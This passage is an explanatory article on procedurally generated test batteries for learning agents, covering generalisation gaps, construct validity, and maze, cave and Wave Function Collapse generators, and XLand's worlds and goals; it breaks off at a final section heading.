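# Procedurally generated task batteries for testing learning agents

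## Why tests for learning agents are generated, and the concepts needed

A procedurally generated task battery is a large set of test tasks, usually hundreds or thousands, that a computer program produces from rules and random numbers. Researchers give the whole set to a learning agent to measure how well it handles situations it did not meet in training. The tasks are mostly mazes and small video games for agents that learn by trial and error, and they are simulated inboxes, databases and software projects for agents built on language models.

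Researchers generate tasks mainly because agents memorise fixed ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game often fails badly on the eleventh. A test made of the same ten levels will never reveal this failure. New levels remove the benefit of memorising, but they do not settle what the test measures, because even ten thousand levels made by one program share the same regularities.

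### One maze

RandomMazes, a simple environment built by Cobbe and colleagues, illustrates the basic terms. The *agent* is the system being tested. It observes, acts and receives a score. In RandomMazes, it sees the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and can move to any empty neighbouring cell. The *environment* is the set of rules that determines what the agent observes, what actions it can take, what those actions do and what earns a reward. A *level* here is one particular maze.

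A program called the *generator* makes the levels. It picks a side length between 3 and 25 and lays out the walls with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins cells at random until a path connects every pair. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices, so the same seed always gives the same maze.

*Reward* is the number that the environment gives the agent after each step. In RandomMazes, the agent receives a constant reward for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many researchers give later rewards less weight, so that a quick solution counts for more. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the return.

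### Scoring a policy over a family of levels

An agent's return on one maze is weak evidence of what it can do. To describe many mazes at once, researchers use the contextual Markov decision process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it with the example of a website and its customers. A customer's behaviour depends on age, location and device, which the website cannot see directly but which stay the same throughout the visit.

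An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The contextual version adds a context *c* that picks out one member of a family of such processes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to levels: the context determines everything about a level except the available actions, and it does not change during an episode. Contexts come from a probability distribution *p(c)*, and the score of a policy π is its average return over that distribution:

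$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\,R(\pi, c)\,\right]$$

Here *R(π, c)* is the expected return of policy *π* on level *c*. In practice a researcher draws many levels, lets the agent play each one and averages the returns.

The score therefore depends on both the agent and *p(c)*. Suppose an agent solves every maze with sides up to 13 and none larger. If all side lengths from 3 to 25 are equally likely, it solves about half of the levels. If the generator only makes mazes with sides of 15 or more, the same agent scores zero.

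In the simplest case, the context is just a seed, but it can also be a list of settings, such as side length, wall colour and goal position. Each property that differs between levels is a *factor of variation*. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks whose only context is a seed limit the precision of research. A researcher who can change only the seed cannot move the goal while keeping the rest of the maze the same, and so cannot easily find out which change made an agent fail.

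### The generalisation gap

To measure generalisation, researchers train an agent on one set of contexts and test it on another. The *generalisation gap* is the agent's average score on the first set minus its average score on the second. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 mazes, and the agents averaged 92.1 on those mazes and 68.1 on new ones, a gap of 24 points. Agents trained on 128,000 mazes scored about 99 on both the training mazes and new ones.

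Those last agents had learned to solve mazes, but a gap of zero does not prove that an agent has learned anything. An agent that moves at random also has a gap close to zero, because it reaches the goal about as often in new mazes as in old ones. Trained agents can have small gaps for a similar reason. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) found small gaps in some of their games only because the agents did poorly on both training and test levels. The gap also misleads when the training and test sets differ in difficulty. If the test mazes were smaller, an agent that had memorised half its training levels might show no gap.

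Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at the test score first and using the gap as a supplement. They add that someone deploying an agent in a new setting may prefer one with a lower test score and a smaller gap, because its performance is less likely to fall far below its training score.

### Construct validity

A high test score with no gap does not show what the agent is good at. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed this problem for psychological tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the designer wants to measure, called the *intended capability*.

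Suppose a designer wants the maze test to measure whether an agent remembers where it has been and plans a route. Kruskal's algorithm produces mazes without loops, and in such a maze a walker who keeps one hand on the wall always reaches the goal. An agent that has learned this rule can solve every training and test maze without remembering its route or planning, as long as the step limit is generous. Its score is perfect and the gap between its training and test scores is zero, but the test has measured only wall-following. More mazes from the same generator would not expose this, but mazes with loops could, because a wall-follower can circle in them forever.

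Large numbers of tasks can create false confidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the hope that many separate measurements of, say, mathematical reasoning will average out the faults of each. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one measurement to the next, but a fault in a generator affects all its levels, so averaging across them leaves it unchanged.

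Tests of language models have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity. One example is a set of questions taken from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Nearly half of the benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size, which can multiply this kind of bias.

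Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Correlations alone cannot rule out the possibility that these abilities simply rise together as models improve. That would not as easily explain why rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

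### From exam questions to generated worlds

Educational testers generated questions long before anyone trained agents on video games. Meisner, Luecht and Reckase (1993), in *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items*, trace the practice to 1963, when Wells Hively proposed the "item form", a sentence with blanks and a list of permitted values for each blank. A linear equation with three blanks, each filled with a whole number from 2 to 20, yields 19³ = 6,859 questions. The review *Automatic item generation* (2023) credits John Bormuth with the first description, also in the 1960s, and notes that the method did not develop until much later.

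Generating questions automatically was attractive partly for security, because test-takers memorise questions and pass them on. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, point out that a reasoning test can then become partly a test of long-term memory. People who sit a test twice usually do better the second time, and using different questions reduces this gain. But Sommer and Arendasy report that when the new questions differ only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions.

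By 1973, critics had noticed a related weakness in item forms, which group questions by how they look even though questions that look alike can require different skills. Meisner and colleagues tested this with eight questions from each of 16 generating algorithms. Six of the algorithms produced questions that differed significantly in difficulty. One of these six asked for the sum of the two solutions of a quadratic equation such as x² + x − 12 = 0, and its questions were harder when the coefficient of x was 1, though nobody had intended that number to affect difficulty.

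Reinforcement learning researchers came to generated tests through Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, became the field's standard test in the 2010s. Each game began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that an algorithm called the Brute could therefore score well by searching for a good sequence of actions, memorising it and replaying it. In the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909, while DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen, scored 3,501. The experimenters then made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123, so DQN was probably not replaying a fixed sequence.

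Random disturbances of this sort don't change the levels themselves, and agents can overfit to the levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a single level of a Zelda-like game. The agents came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others.

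In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained that the field was in effect training on the test set. They took 58 levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held out 11 for testing. An agent could practise on each test level for a million time steps. A script that ignored the screen and repeated whatever had earned reward scored 1,904, while PPO, a standard learning algorithm, scored 1,489 when it started from scratch. PPO with prior training on the other 47 levels reached 3,128, so that training helped, though human players averaged 7,438. The benchmark's weakness was its small number of levels. When Cobbe and colleagues presented Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that grew out of an earlier single game, CoinRun, they wrote that agents struggled to generalise from so few levels and that progress was hard to measure.

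In all of these suites, a person still wrote the rules of each game. Language models now write the rules as well. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field in which programs produce whole environments, including their tools, data and scoring. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that turns a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" into working environments, and that made 1,040 of them for 80 dollars. Li and colleagues report that researchers have good methods for checking that environments work correctly, but that there is too little research on how to evaluate their diversity, complexity and realism.

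### Training, testing and what a battery should achieve

*ClawEnvKit* offers its output for both training and evaluation, but the two uses have different requirements. A training level is good if the agent learns from it. It helps if levels get harder as the agent improves, and Li and colleagues consider this adjustment one of the main advantages of environments over fixed datasets. A few unsolvable levels waste little except computing time.

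Agents' average test scores can be compared only if every agent faces the same distribution of levels. Faulty levels also do more harm in testing than in training. An unsolvable maze lowers the maximum score any agent can reach, and an error in the scoring rule can rank a worse agent above a better one. If the same generator makes both the training and test levels, a good result shows only that the agent can handle levels from that generator.

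The designer of a battery wants *coverage*, meaning that the tasks represent as much as possible of the space of relevant tasks. The designer also wants control over difficulty and scores that show which ability an agent lacks. These aims conflict. Adding doors, keys, enemies and new textures to the maze increases coverage, but a failure then has many possible causes, and nobody knows in advance how hard a given combination will be. Varying only the maze's side length gives results that are easy to interpret, but only on one narrow question. Keeping difficulty even also reduces coverage, because the generator has to discard unusual levels.

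Procgen gives its generating programs as much freedom as basic constraints allow, even though levels of the same game then differ widely in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues prefer to combine random generation with factors that the researcher can set. This makes the levels somewhat less surprising, but it lets the researcher know what changed between a success and a failure.

Neither choice removes the risk of *shortcuts*, ways to score well without the intended capability. Wall-following and the Brute's replay of memorised actions are both examples. Many shortcuts rely on a property that the generator never varies. In CoinRun, a new seed rearranges the obstacles but always leaves the coin at the far right, so an agent that has learned to dodge obstacles and keep heading right will collect it, whether or not coins affect its behaviour.

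## Deciding what the test should measure and what may vary

Building a battery starts with naming the capability it is meant to test. In CoinRun, for example, the coin can stay at the far right if the designer only wants to test whether agents can run and jump past obstacles, but it has to appear in other places to test whether agents look for coins. Once the capability is named, the designer can go through the properties that a generator could vary and decide which of them should change what a level requires of the agent.

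### Radicals and incidentals

Psychologists who generate test questions have made this kind of decision for decades. *Towards a theory of algorithm-determined cognitive test construction* (1990) called the features that contribute to a question's difficulty *radicals*. The designer varies the radicals within tight limits and lets the other features vary at random. Later authors call the other features *incidentals*, a term they take from Sidney Irvine's chapter in Irvine and Kyllonen's *Item generation for test development* (2002). The 1990 researchers gave young army recruits five short tests, each in four versions that an algorithm had written to be equivalent, and found that the versions were statistically equivalent.

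Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026), in *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, give the example of a test in which people memorise lists of numbers. The number of digits in each number is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular numbers are incidentals, although the generator may have to leave out numbers such as 222 that are unusually easy to remember.

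That exception matters because calling a feature incidental is a prediction that can fail. Jahn and colleagues work with a memory test in which people study 20 framed emblems for one minute and then pick the right frame for each. The radical is how similar the shapes are. The incidentals are the pairing of emblems with frames, the order on the page and the choice of wrong answers. An earlier study of this test found that the radical mostly determined the difficulty, but the incidentals also had some effect. At the middle level of difficulty, people remembered 9 or 10 pairs on average, and the predicted scores for two supposedly equivalent versions differed by 1.11.

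Jahn and colleagues describe two ways of checking for such effects. Researchers can give everyone the same versions, which shows whether a particular version is harder than it should be. They can also give each person different versions, which covers many more versions but cannot separate the effect of a version from how one person happened to do on it. Doing both is easier with learning agents, since an agent can play thousands of levels without getting tired.

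The appearance of a maze can affect how quickly people solve it. In *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving*, Semizer, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the look of small mazes but not their paths. In each of two experiments, 24 people decided whether a path connected two corners. They took 1.00 seconds on average when the paths were thick and 0.82 seconds when they were thin. Wavy walls raised the average from 1.02 to 1.12 seconds. Appearance had no significant effect on errors, but errors were so rare (1 to 3 per cent) that an effect would have been hard to detect. On this evidence, wall style is a radical in a test scored by speed and may be an incidental in a test scored by correct answers. An agent that learns from pixels could react differently from a person, so the designer has to repeat the check with agents.

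Difficulty alone is also not a good enough criterion for designing a battery. Making the walls almost the same colour as the floor would make a maze harder, but it would also make the score a worse measure of planning, because the added difficulty has nothing to do with planning a route. Conversely, Sommer and Arendasy describe questions that are equally difficult but have different radicals, which test developers call psychometrically matched instances. A large maze without doors and a small maze with two locked doors might be such a pair. Replacing one with the other would leave the average score unchanged but alter what the test measures.

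### Where variation can enter

Kirk and colleagues sort variation by the part of the environment it affects and count how many of 55 environments vary each part. Most (34) vary more than one part, so the counts add up to more than 55.

| Part that varies | What differs between levels | Example in a maze | Environments (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | What is where when the episode begins | Layout of the walls, position of the goal | 42 |
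| Observation | How the agent perceives the same situation | Colour of the walls, size of the visible area | 29 |
| Reward | What earns reward | A red square is the goal in one level, a blue one in another | 20 |
| Dynamics | What follows from an action | A slippery floor on which some steps fail | 19 |

Convenience explains much of this pattern. Kirk and colleagues point out that rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is also difficult because the agent usually needs some indication of the current goal, without which no single policy could solve all the levels. Only one of the 55 environments varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. A good score on a typical battery of this kind is therefore evidence that an agent can handle new arrangements and perhaps new appearances,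 but much weaker evidence that it can handle new physics or new goals.

Two factors can belong to the same part of an environment even if only one of them is a radical. Wall colour and the size of the visible area both belong to the observation, but an agent that sees only the nearest cells has to remember more of the maze, whereas changing the walls from green to blue does not add to what it must remember. It helps to keep radicals separate from other factors in the generator, as AutoEnv, a system in which language models write whole environments, does with rules and appearance.

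### Generators that take only a seed

The designer also has to decide how much of the generator researchers can see and control. Of the 55 environments, 21 rely at least partly on a generator that takes only a seed and returns a level. A *controllable* generator accepts a value for each factor of variation, such as wall colour, number of doors or coefficient of friction. The two may work the same way internally. A seed-only maze generator also sets a side length and a number of doors, but it draws them at random and does not report them.

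Kirk and colleagues object to seed-only benchmarks because they lack this information. Seeds have no order or structure, so the maze from seed 4,017 is no more like the maze from seed 4,018 than like any other. A researcher who has only seeds can decide how many levels to train on but cannot, for instance, keep all the large mazes for the test. If an agent fails on a third of the levels, someone has to label the levels or analyze the generator's code to find out what those levels have in common. Labels alone are not enough for an experiment, because the researcher must also be able to set a factor to a chosen value, which often takes more work than measuring it.

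Seed-only generation also makes it hard to test whether agents can recombine what they have learned. An agent might train on large mazes without doors and small mazes with doors, then be tested on large mazes with doors. This tests recombination only if large mazes with doors never came up in training, which Kirk and colleagues note is difficult to verify in Procgen.

*CARL* (2021), which presents environments with adjustable physics and other settings, adds the objection that in a procedurally generated game, the agent has to work out from the screen what sort of level it is in. If it fails, it may not have recognised the situation, or it may not have known how to act in it. *CARL* concludes that these benchmarks are better for testing how well agents learn to represent what they see than how well they generalise. It proposes environments that can give the agent the relevant facts directly,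 such as the types of enemy in the level.

This objection is about what the agent knows, while the survey's argument is about what the researcher knows. A designer can treat these separately, for example by having the generator record the floor's friction for the researcher but hide it from the agent. Hiding it is often better, because whoever deploys the agent may not know the friction either, and then working it out is part of the ability that matters. Running the same levels with and without this information would show how much of the failure comes from not recognising the situation.

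### Why Procgen's designers left the generator free

Cobbe and colleagues let Procgen's generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when other characters appear. An agent can master a game only by coping with all of this variation at once, which the designers considered harder and more relevant than learning a handful of levels.

One of their experiments shows what happens without the variety. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, always starting at the first and moving on only after success. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when they were switched to random levels, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

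The experiment strongly supports varying the levels, but it gives no reason to hide how they vary, since a generator can draw every value at random by default and still report what it drew. Kirk and colleagues agree that random generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of layouts. Some environments already combine random generation with the control they recommend. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D climbing game, a program generates the floor plans while the researcher can set the visual features. In MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack, the researcher can specify an environment in a description language and let a generator fill in whatever is left open.

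Comparability is a better argument for the closed generator. Procgen offers two settings, easy and hard, so researchers who use the same setting and training procedure know that they have run the same test. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that more flexible benchmarks let researchers evaluate methods under slightly different conditions, which may favour one method over another. They suggest that researchers use a standard protocol, or at least state exactly which one they used.

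Procgen's two difficulty settings are coarse, however, because each applies to the whole distribution of levels. An average over the hard setting still mixes easy levels with hard ones, and the seed doesn't indicate how hard a given level is.

### Opening the generator: C-Procgen

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, rewrote Procgen's code so that researchers can see and set the values behind each level. The paper shows examples of easy-mode levels that are harder than some hard-mode ones. Researchers can now choose the number of lanes in Leaper, a game where the agent crosses lanes of traffic and water, which the original did not allow. They can also set the size of mazes, the agent's speed, the visible area and the rewards, among many other things. They can change the values between episodes, or let the generator set them and then read them. Each step of a game takes about 10 per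 cent longer than in the original.

The same researchers used this access in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024). In the game Ninja, where the agent jumps between platforms and avoids bombs, they scored each combination of settings separately throughout training. The agents did well early on levels with a single section and no extra gaps or bombs, but only much later on levels with five sections, wide gaps and many bombs. A single curve of the average score would have risen steadily and hidden this difference.

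The settings also showed that wider gaps always come with more bombs in the original Ninja game, where the probability of a bomb is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the range of gaps. An agent that fails on levels with wide gaps may be bad at long jumps, bad at avoiding bombs or both, and testing it on more seeds would not show which. A researcher who can set the gap range and bomb probability independently could find out with a few hundred levels.

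The 2023 version exposed over 200 parameters. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that so many settings are hard to manage, that results from different studies become hard to compare, and that they supply no standard evaluation protocol. To make a battery, someone still has to choose a few factors and fix their values for every agent.

### Levels that people can understand: AMaze

*AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024) presents a maze generator with few settings, whose effects a person can see at a glance. The main settings are the maze's width and height, a seed, and the probabilities of two kinds of misleading sign. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It perceives only its current cell and the direction it came from. At each intersection on the correct path, a sign called a *clue* points the right way. A *lure* stands in a corridor and points backwards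 or into a wall, so the agent can immediately recognise it as wrong. A *trap* replaces a clue and points to a dead end, and the consequences of following it may appear only many steps later.

The settings define classes of maze. "Trivial" mazes have no intersections, "simple" ones have intersections with honest signs, and "complex" ones contain both lures and traps. Two mazes with the same settings can still differ a lot because of the seed, so Godin-Dubois and colleagues also compute measures for each finished maze. One is its *surprisingness*, the entropy of what the agent perceives along the best route:

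$$S(M) = -\sum_{i} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

Here *p(i)* is the share of the route on which the agent perceives input *i*. Surprisingness is 0 if every cell on the route looks the same, and 2 if four different inputs are equally common. A second measure, *deceptiveness*, reflects how often the agent may encounter misleading signs. Among 500,000 mazes, the trivial ones had few distinct levels of surprisingness, and the complex ones had the highest values of both measures.

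These measures let a researcher check whether levels that should be alike are alike. But AMaze tests a different ability from the mazes described so far, so two batteries of generated mazes can measure very different things. Since signs mark the way and the agent sees one cell at a time, success depends on reading signs and judging which to trust. An agent could do very well without planning a route or remembering where it has been.

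### A maze battery as an example

A small battery of mazes is enough to show most of the problems that come up in building larger ones. Its intended capability is planning a route through an unfamiliar maze, including detours to fetch keys. The designer lets four things vary:

- The side of the maze is 9, 13 or 17 cells long.
- The maze has zero, one or two locked doors, and the key to each door lies somewhere in the maze.
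- The walls have one of six colours.
- A seed determines the layout.

Side length and the number of doors are the intended radicals. The largest mazes have more than three times as many cells as the smallest, and each door adds something to fetch before the agent can reach the goal. Because every size occurs with every number of doors, a researcher can separate their effects, which the original Ninja does not allow. Colour should be an incidental, because a drop in scores when the walls turn blue would show a weakness in something other than planning.

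The layout is harder to classify. The designer wants it to vary so that agents cannot memorise the mazes, ideally without changing the difficulty much. But one 13-cell maze may have a short, direct route to the goal while another has a long route with many dead ends. The designer could measure the shortest route in each maze and either record its length or treat it as another radical.

Three sizes, three numbers of doors and six colours make 54 combinations. With 100 seeds for each, the battery has 5,400 levels, but these cover only nine combinations of size and number of doors, with 600 levels each. If those levels were independent, an agent's success rate on one of these nine combinations would have a standard error of at most about two percentage points. Using 1,000 seeds would raise the total to 54,000 levels and reduce that maximum to about 0.6 points, but would not add any combinations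 of size and number of doors.

The designer can isolate the effect of wall colour without adding levels by using the same 100 seeds for every colour. Each layout then appears once in each of the six colours, so any consistent difference in an agent's results between colours must come from the colour itself. This works only if changing the colour doesn't change the layout, and it reduces the number of distinct layouts to at most 900.

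Using more seeds would not add a slippery floor, a new kind of goal or a maze with sides of 25 cells. To include these, the designer has to extend the generator or write a few probe tasks by hand.

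## Generating levels by algorithm and checking that they can be solved

The maze battery needs a program that can lay out a 17-cell maze with two locked doors without ever putting a key behind the door it opens. Most level generators use a few well-known algorithms, each of which makes some kinds of level common and others rare. Some algorithms guarantee that an agent can reach the goal. With the others, the designer has to check the levels after generating them, and how the designer handles the unsolvable ones affects which levels the battery contains.

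### Mazes from Kruskal's algorithm

Kruskal's algorithm starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. It goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. A 3 by 3 grid has nine cells and twelve walls. Number the cells from 1 to 9, row by row, and write 2|5 for the wall between cells 2 and 5. One random order gives this result:

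| Wall | Action | Connected groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2\|5 | Remove | {2, 5} |
| 8\|9 | Remove | {2, 5}, {8, 9} |
| 1\|2 | Remove | {1, 2, 5}, {8, 9} |
| 5\|6 | Remove | {1, 2, 5, 6}, {8, 9} |
| 1\|4 | Remove | {1, 2, 4, 5, 6}, {8, 9} |
| 4\|5 | Keep | No change |
| 6\|9 | Remove | {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9} |
| 3\|6 | Remove | All cells except 7 |
| 5\|8 | Keep | No change |
| 2\|3 | Keep | No change |
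| 4\|7 | Remove | All nine cells |
| 7\|8 | Keep | No change |

The algorithm always removes eight walls in this example, because turning nine separate cells into one group takes eight mergers. The finished maze has a single route between any two cells. The route from cell 1 to cell 9 runs through cells 2, 5 and 6. The designer can therefore put the start and the goal anywhere without checking that a route exists.

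A 3 by 3 grid allows 192 different mazes with exactly one path between any two cells, but Kruskal's algorithm does not produce them equally often. On larger grids it tends to produce many short dead ends. A depth-first generator digs one passage until it gets stuck, then backs up to the last cell with an unvisited neighbour, which results in long corridors with few branches. Wilson's algorithm, which builds a maze from random walks with their loops erased, gives every maze the same probability. Two batteries of 13-cell mazes can therefore contain different numbers of wrong turnings only because different algorithms generated them.

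Cobbe and colleagues use Kruskal's algorithm in three Procgen games. In one of them, Chaser, where the agent collects orbs while enemies pursue it, the generator then removes walls until no dead ends remain, which adds the loops that an ordinary Kruskal maze lacks.

### Caves from cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid in which all cells change at the same time according to one rule, which depends on their neighbours. In 2010, Johnson, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Cellular automata for real-time generation of infinite cave levels*, used one to make endless caves for a video game. Their generator turns a random half of the cells in a 50 by 50 grid into rock and leaves the rest as floor. It then applies this rule several times:

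$$x_{t+1}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{d \in N(c)} x_t(d) \ge 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x_t(c)* is 1 if cell *c* is rock after *t* rounds and 0 if it is floor, and *N(c)* is the set of its eight neighbours. A floor cell with six rock neighbours becomes rock, and a rock cell with only four becomes floor. After the first round, a cell away from the edge is rock with probability 93/256, or about 36 per cent, which is the chance of at least five heads in eight coin tosses. After a few rounds, smooth-walled caves replace the scattered specks.

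The rule does not guarantee that the caves connect. Johnson and colleagues generate neighbouring grids together, and where two of them have no connection, the program digs a tunnel between the floor cells nearest the border, then runs the rule twice more to smooth the result. The tunnel must be more than one cell wide to survive the smoothing. Each cell in a straight one-cell tunnel through solid rock has six rock neighbours, so the smoothing would fill it in again, while each cell in a two-cell tunnel has only three. A designer who checks for a route before the last smoothing step may therefore approve a cave that ends up blocked.

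In *Constructive Generation Methods for Dungeons and Levels*, Shaker, Liapis and colleagues call generators like this one "constructive", meaning that they run once in a short, fixed time and do not evaluate their own output. They point out that each setting of the cave generator affects several features of the map, and that a designer cannot request a given number of rooms with given connections. The initial share of rock is easy to vary in a battery, but its effect on what the agent has to do is therefore hard to predict.

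### Tile layouts from Wave Function Collapse

Maxim Gumin, a game developer, released Wave Function Collapse in 2016. It fills a grid with tiles, such as floors, ramps and walls, under rules about which tiles may stand next to each other. The designer can write these rules or let the program extract them from an example image. *Tile Pattern KL-Divergence for Analysing and Evolving Game Levels* (2019) describes the main loop:

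1. List the tiles that the rules still allow at each open location.
2. Find the location with the lowest entropy, which is roughly the one with the fewest options left.
3. Pick one of its options at random, often favouring tiles that are common in the example.
4. Update the other locations and repeat, until the grid is full or some location has no options left.

Suppose each of three squares in a row can hold low floor, high floor or a ramp. Low floor may not touch high floor, and two ramps may not touch. If the program puts low floor on the first square, the second can be low floor or a ramp, and the third can still be anything. If it then puts high floor on the third square, only a ramp fits in the middle.

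On a two-dimensional grid, earlier choices can leave a location with no options. Heaton (2018), in *The Wavefunction Collapse Algorithm explained very clearly*, says the easiest remedy is to discard the layout and start again. Karth and Smith (2017), in *WaveFunctionCollapse is Constraint Solving in the Wild*, compare the algorithm with ordinary constraint solvers, which typically undo a recent choice and try another. Gumin's version never undoes a choice. Karth and Smith add that generators built on constraint solvers can give strong guarantees about their output, but that their running time is unpredictable.

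A layout can obey every local rule and still place the goal on a ledge the agent cannot reach. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) notes that Wave Function Collapse cannot learn that a path must exist between two tiles, or that a tile must appear a fixed number of times. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (2025) states that the algorithm struggles to ensure solvability and a balanced distribution of resources.

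Some generators take solvability into account while building a level. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) describes a method by Lee, Partlan and Cooper, who worked out the player's possible paths in advance and turned them into rules about neighbouring tiles. Facey and Cooper instead gave the grid a third dimension that holds the steps of a solution, so filling the grid produces both a level and a way to solve it.

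### XLand's worlds and goals

XLand is a 3D environment from DeepMind in which up to three players move around, carry objects and pursue goals. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generate its landscapes with the Wave Function Collapse algorithm, using ramps, diagonal pieces and floors at six heights. The largest connected area of exposed floor becomes the playable area, and the generator places objects inside it. Disconnected pockets may exist, but the task does not use them.

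The same landscape can serve for many tasks because the goals come from a separate generator. XLand builds goals out of *predicates*, statements about the current situation that are either true or false. There are four relations (near, on, see and hold), and "near" means within one metre. Applied to nine objects, two players and five floor colours, these relations give 212 predicates, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere". A goal can also use the negation of any predicate. Predicates joined by AND form an option, and options joined by OR form a goal. The reward for goal *g* in situation *s* is

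$$r_g(s) = \max_{i}\left[\min_{j}\ \phi_{ij}(s)\right]$$

where *φ_ij(s)* is 1 if predicate *j* of option *i* is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. A player receives this reward at each of the 900 steps in an episode, so it pays to satisfy the goal early and keep it satisfied.

One of the games is a version of rock-paper-scissors. Both players have the same goal, with three options:

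- Hold the yellow sphere while the opponent holds neither the yellow nor the purple one.
- Hold the purple sphere while the opponent holds neither the purple nor the black one.
- Hold the black sphere while the opponent holds neither the black nor the yellow one.

If Anna holds yellow and Ben holds black, all three predicates in Anna's first option are true, so she gets 1. Ben's third option fails because Anna holds yellow, so he gets 0. If Ben swaps black for purple, Anna's first option fails and Ben's second succeeds. Players see their own goal but not their opponent's, so they have to watch what the other player does to win.

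Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by taking every combination of true and false predicates that rewards at least one player, and finding the share in which another player gets no reward. This share is 1 for rock-paper-scissors and 0 if both players want exactly the same thing. Combining predicates at random gave a poor mixture of games and almost never produced a fully competitive one, so the generator starts from a random game and edits it towards a chosen level of competitiveness and balance. It might negate a predicate or copy an option from the other player's goal, and it keeps the edit that helps most. It repeats the search ten times and uses the best game.

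### How many worlds and games XLand contains

Stooke and colleagues estimate that XLand has more than 10¹⁶ different layouts of 9 by 9 tiles. They count only layouts with a connected area that covers at least half of the world, in which a player can get from any point to any other and cannot leave by accident. To find a lower limit, they vary the heights of 25 alternate tiles and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. With six possible heights per tile, this gives 6²⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. In 200,000 random samples, about 0.07 per cent formed a single connected area, which reduces the number to about 2 × 10¹⁶. They present this figure as already corrected for eight rotations and reflections, but dividing it by eight gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The true number could be much larger, because the method uses only one rule for filling in the remaining tiles.

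The XLand paper puts the number of two-player games at more than 10³⁷. This figure assumes about 200 predicates and goals with three options of three predicates each. It also assumes that each predicate can be true independently of the others, which is not quite right, because two objects within a metre of each other usually have a clear line between them, and XLand counts that as one "seeing" the other. For these numbers, the paper's formulas give a lower limit of about 2 × 10³⁴ and an upper limit of about 5 × 10³⁶, so the stated figure is too high by at least a factor of two. Even the lower limit is far more than a battery needs, and a large count does not prove variety, since many of the games differ only in the colours of the objects.

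### Worlds that evolve with an agent

Stooke and colleagues also tried using an agent's performance to decide which worlds to keep. The agent's only goal was to be near a yellow cube. Training began with a single world, an open room. At regular intervals the program picked a world from the training set and made a slightly altered copy, for example by changing some of the landscape or moving objects. The agent then played 100 episodes in the copy without learning from them. If it scored in at least one episode but in fewer than half, the program added the copy to the training set. As the agent improved, the program removed worlds that no longer met this condition.

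The worlds became steadily more complex. They developed long routes, forks, hidden goals and narrow paths that the agent easily fell off, although nobody had written a rule requiring any of these.

This is an efficient way to find training levels from which an agent can still learn. Using those levels as a test is riskier because they reflect one agent's weaknesses. If that agent often fell off narrow paths, the set will contain many narrow paths, and a second agent with better balance but worse memory may look stronger than it would on an independent set of levels.

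### Checking that a level can be solved

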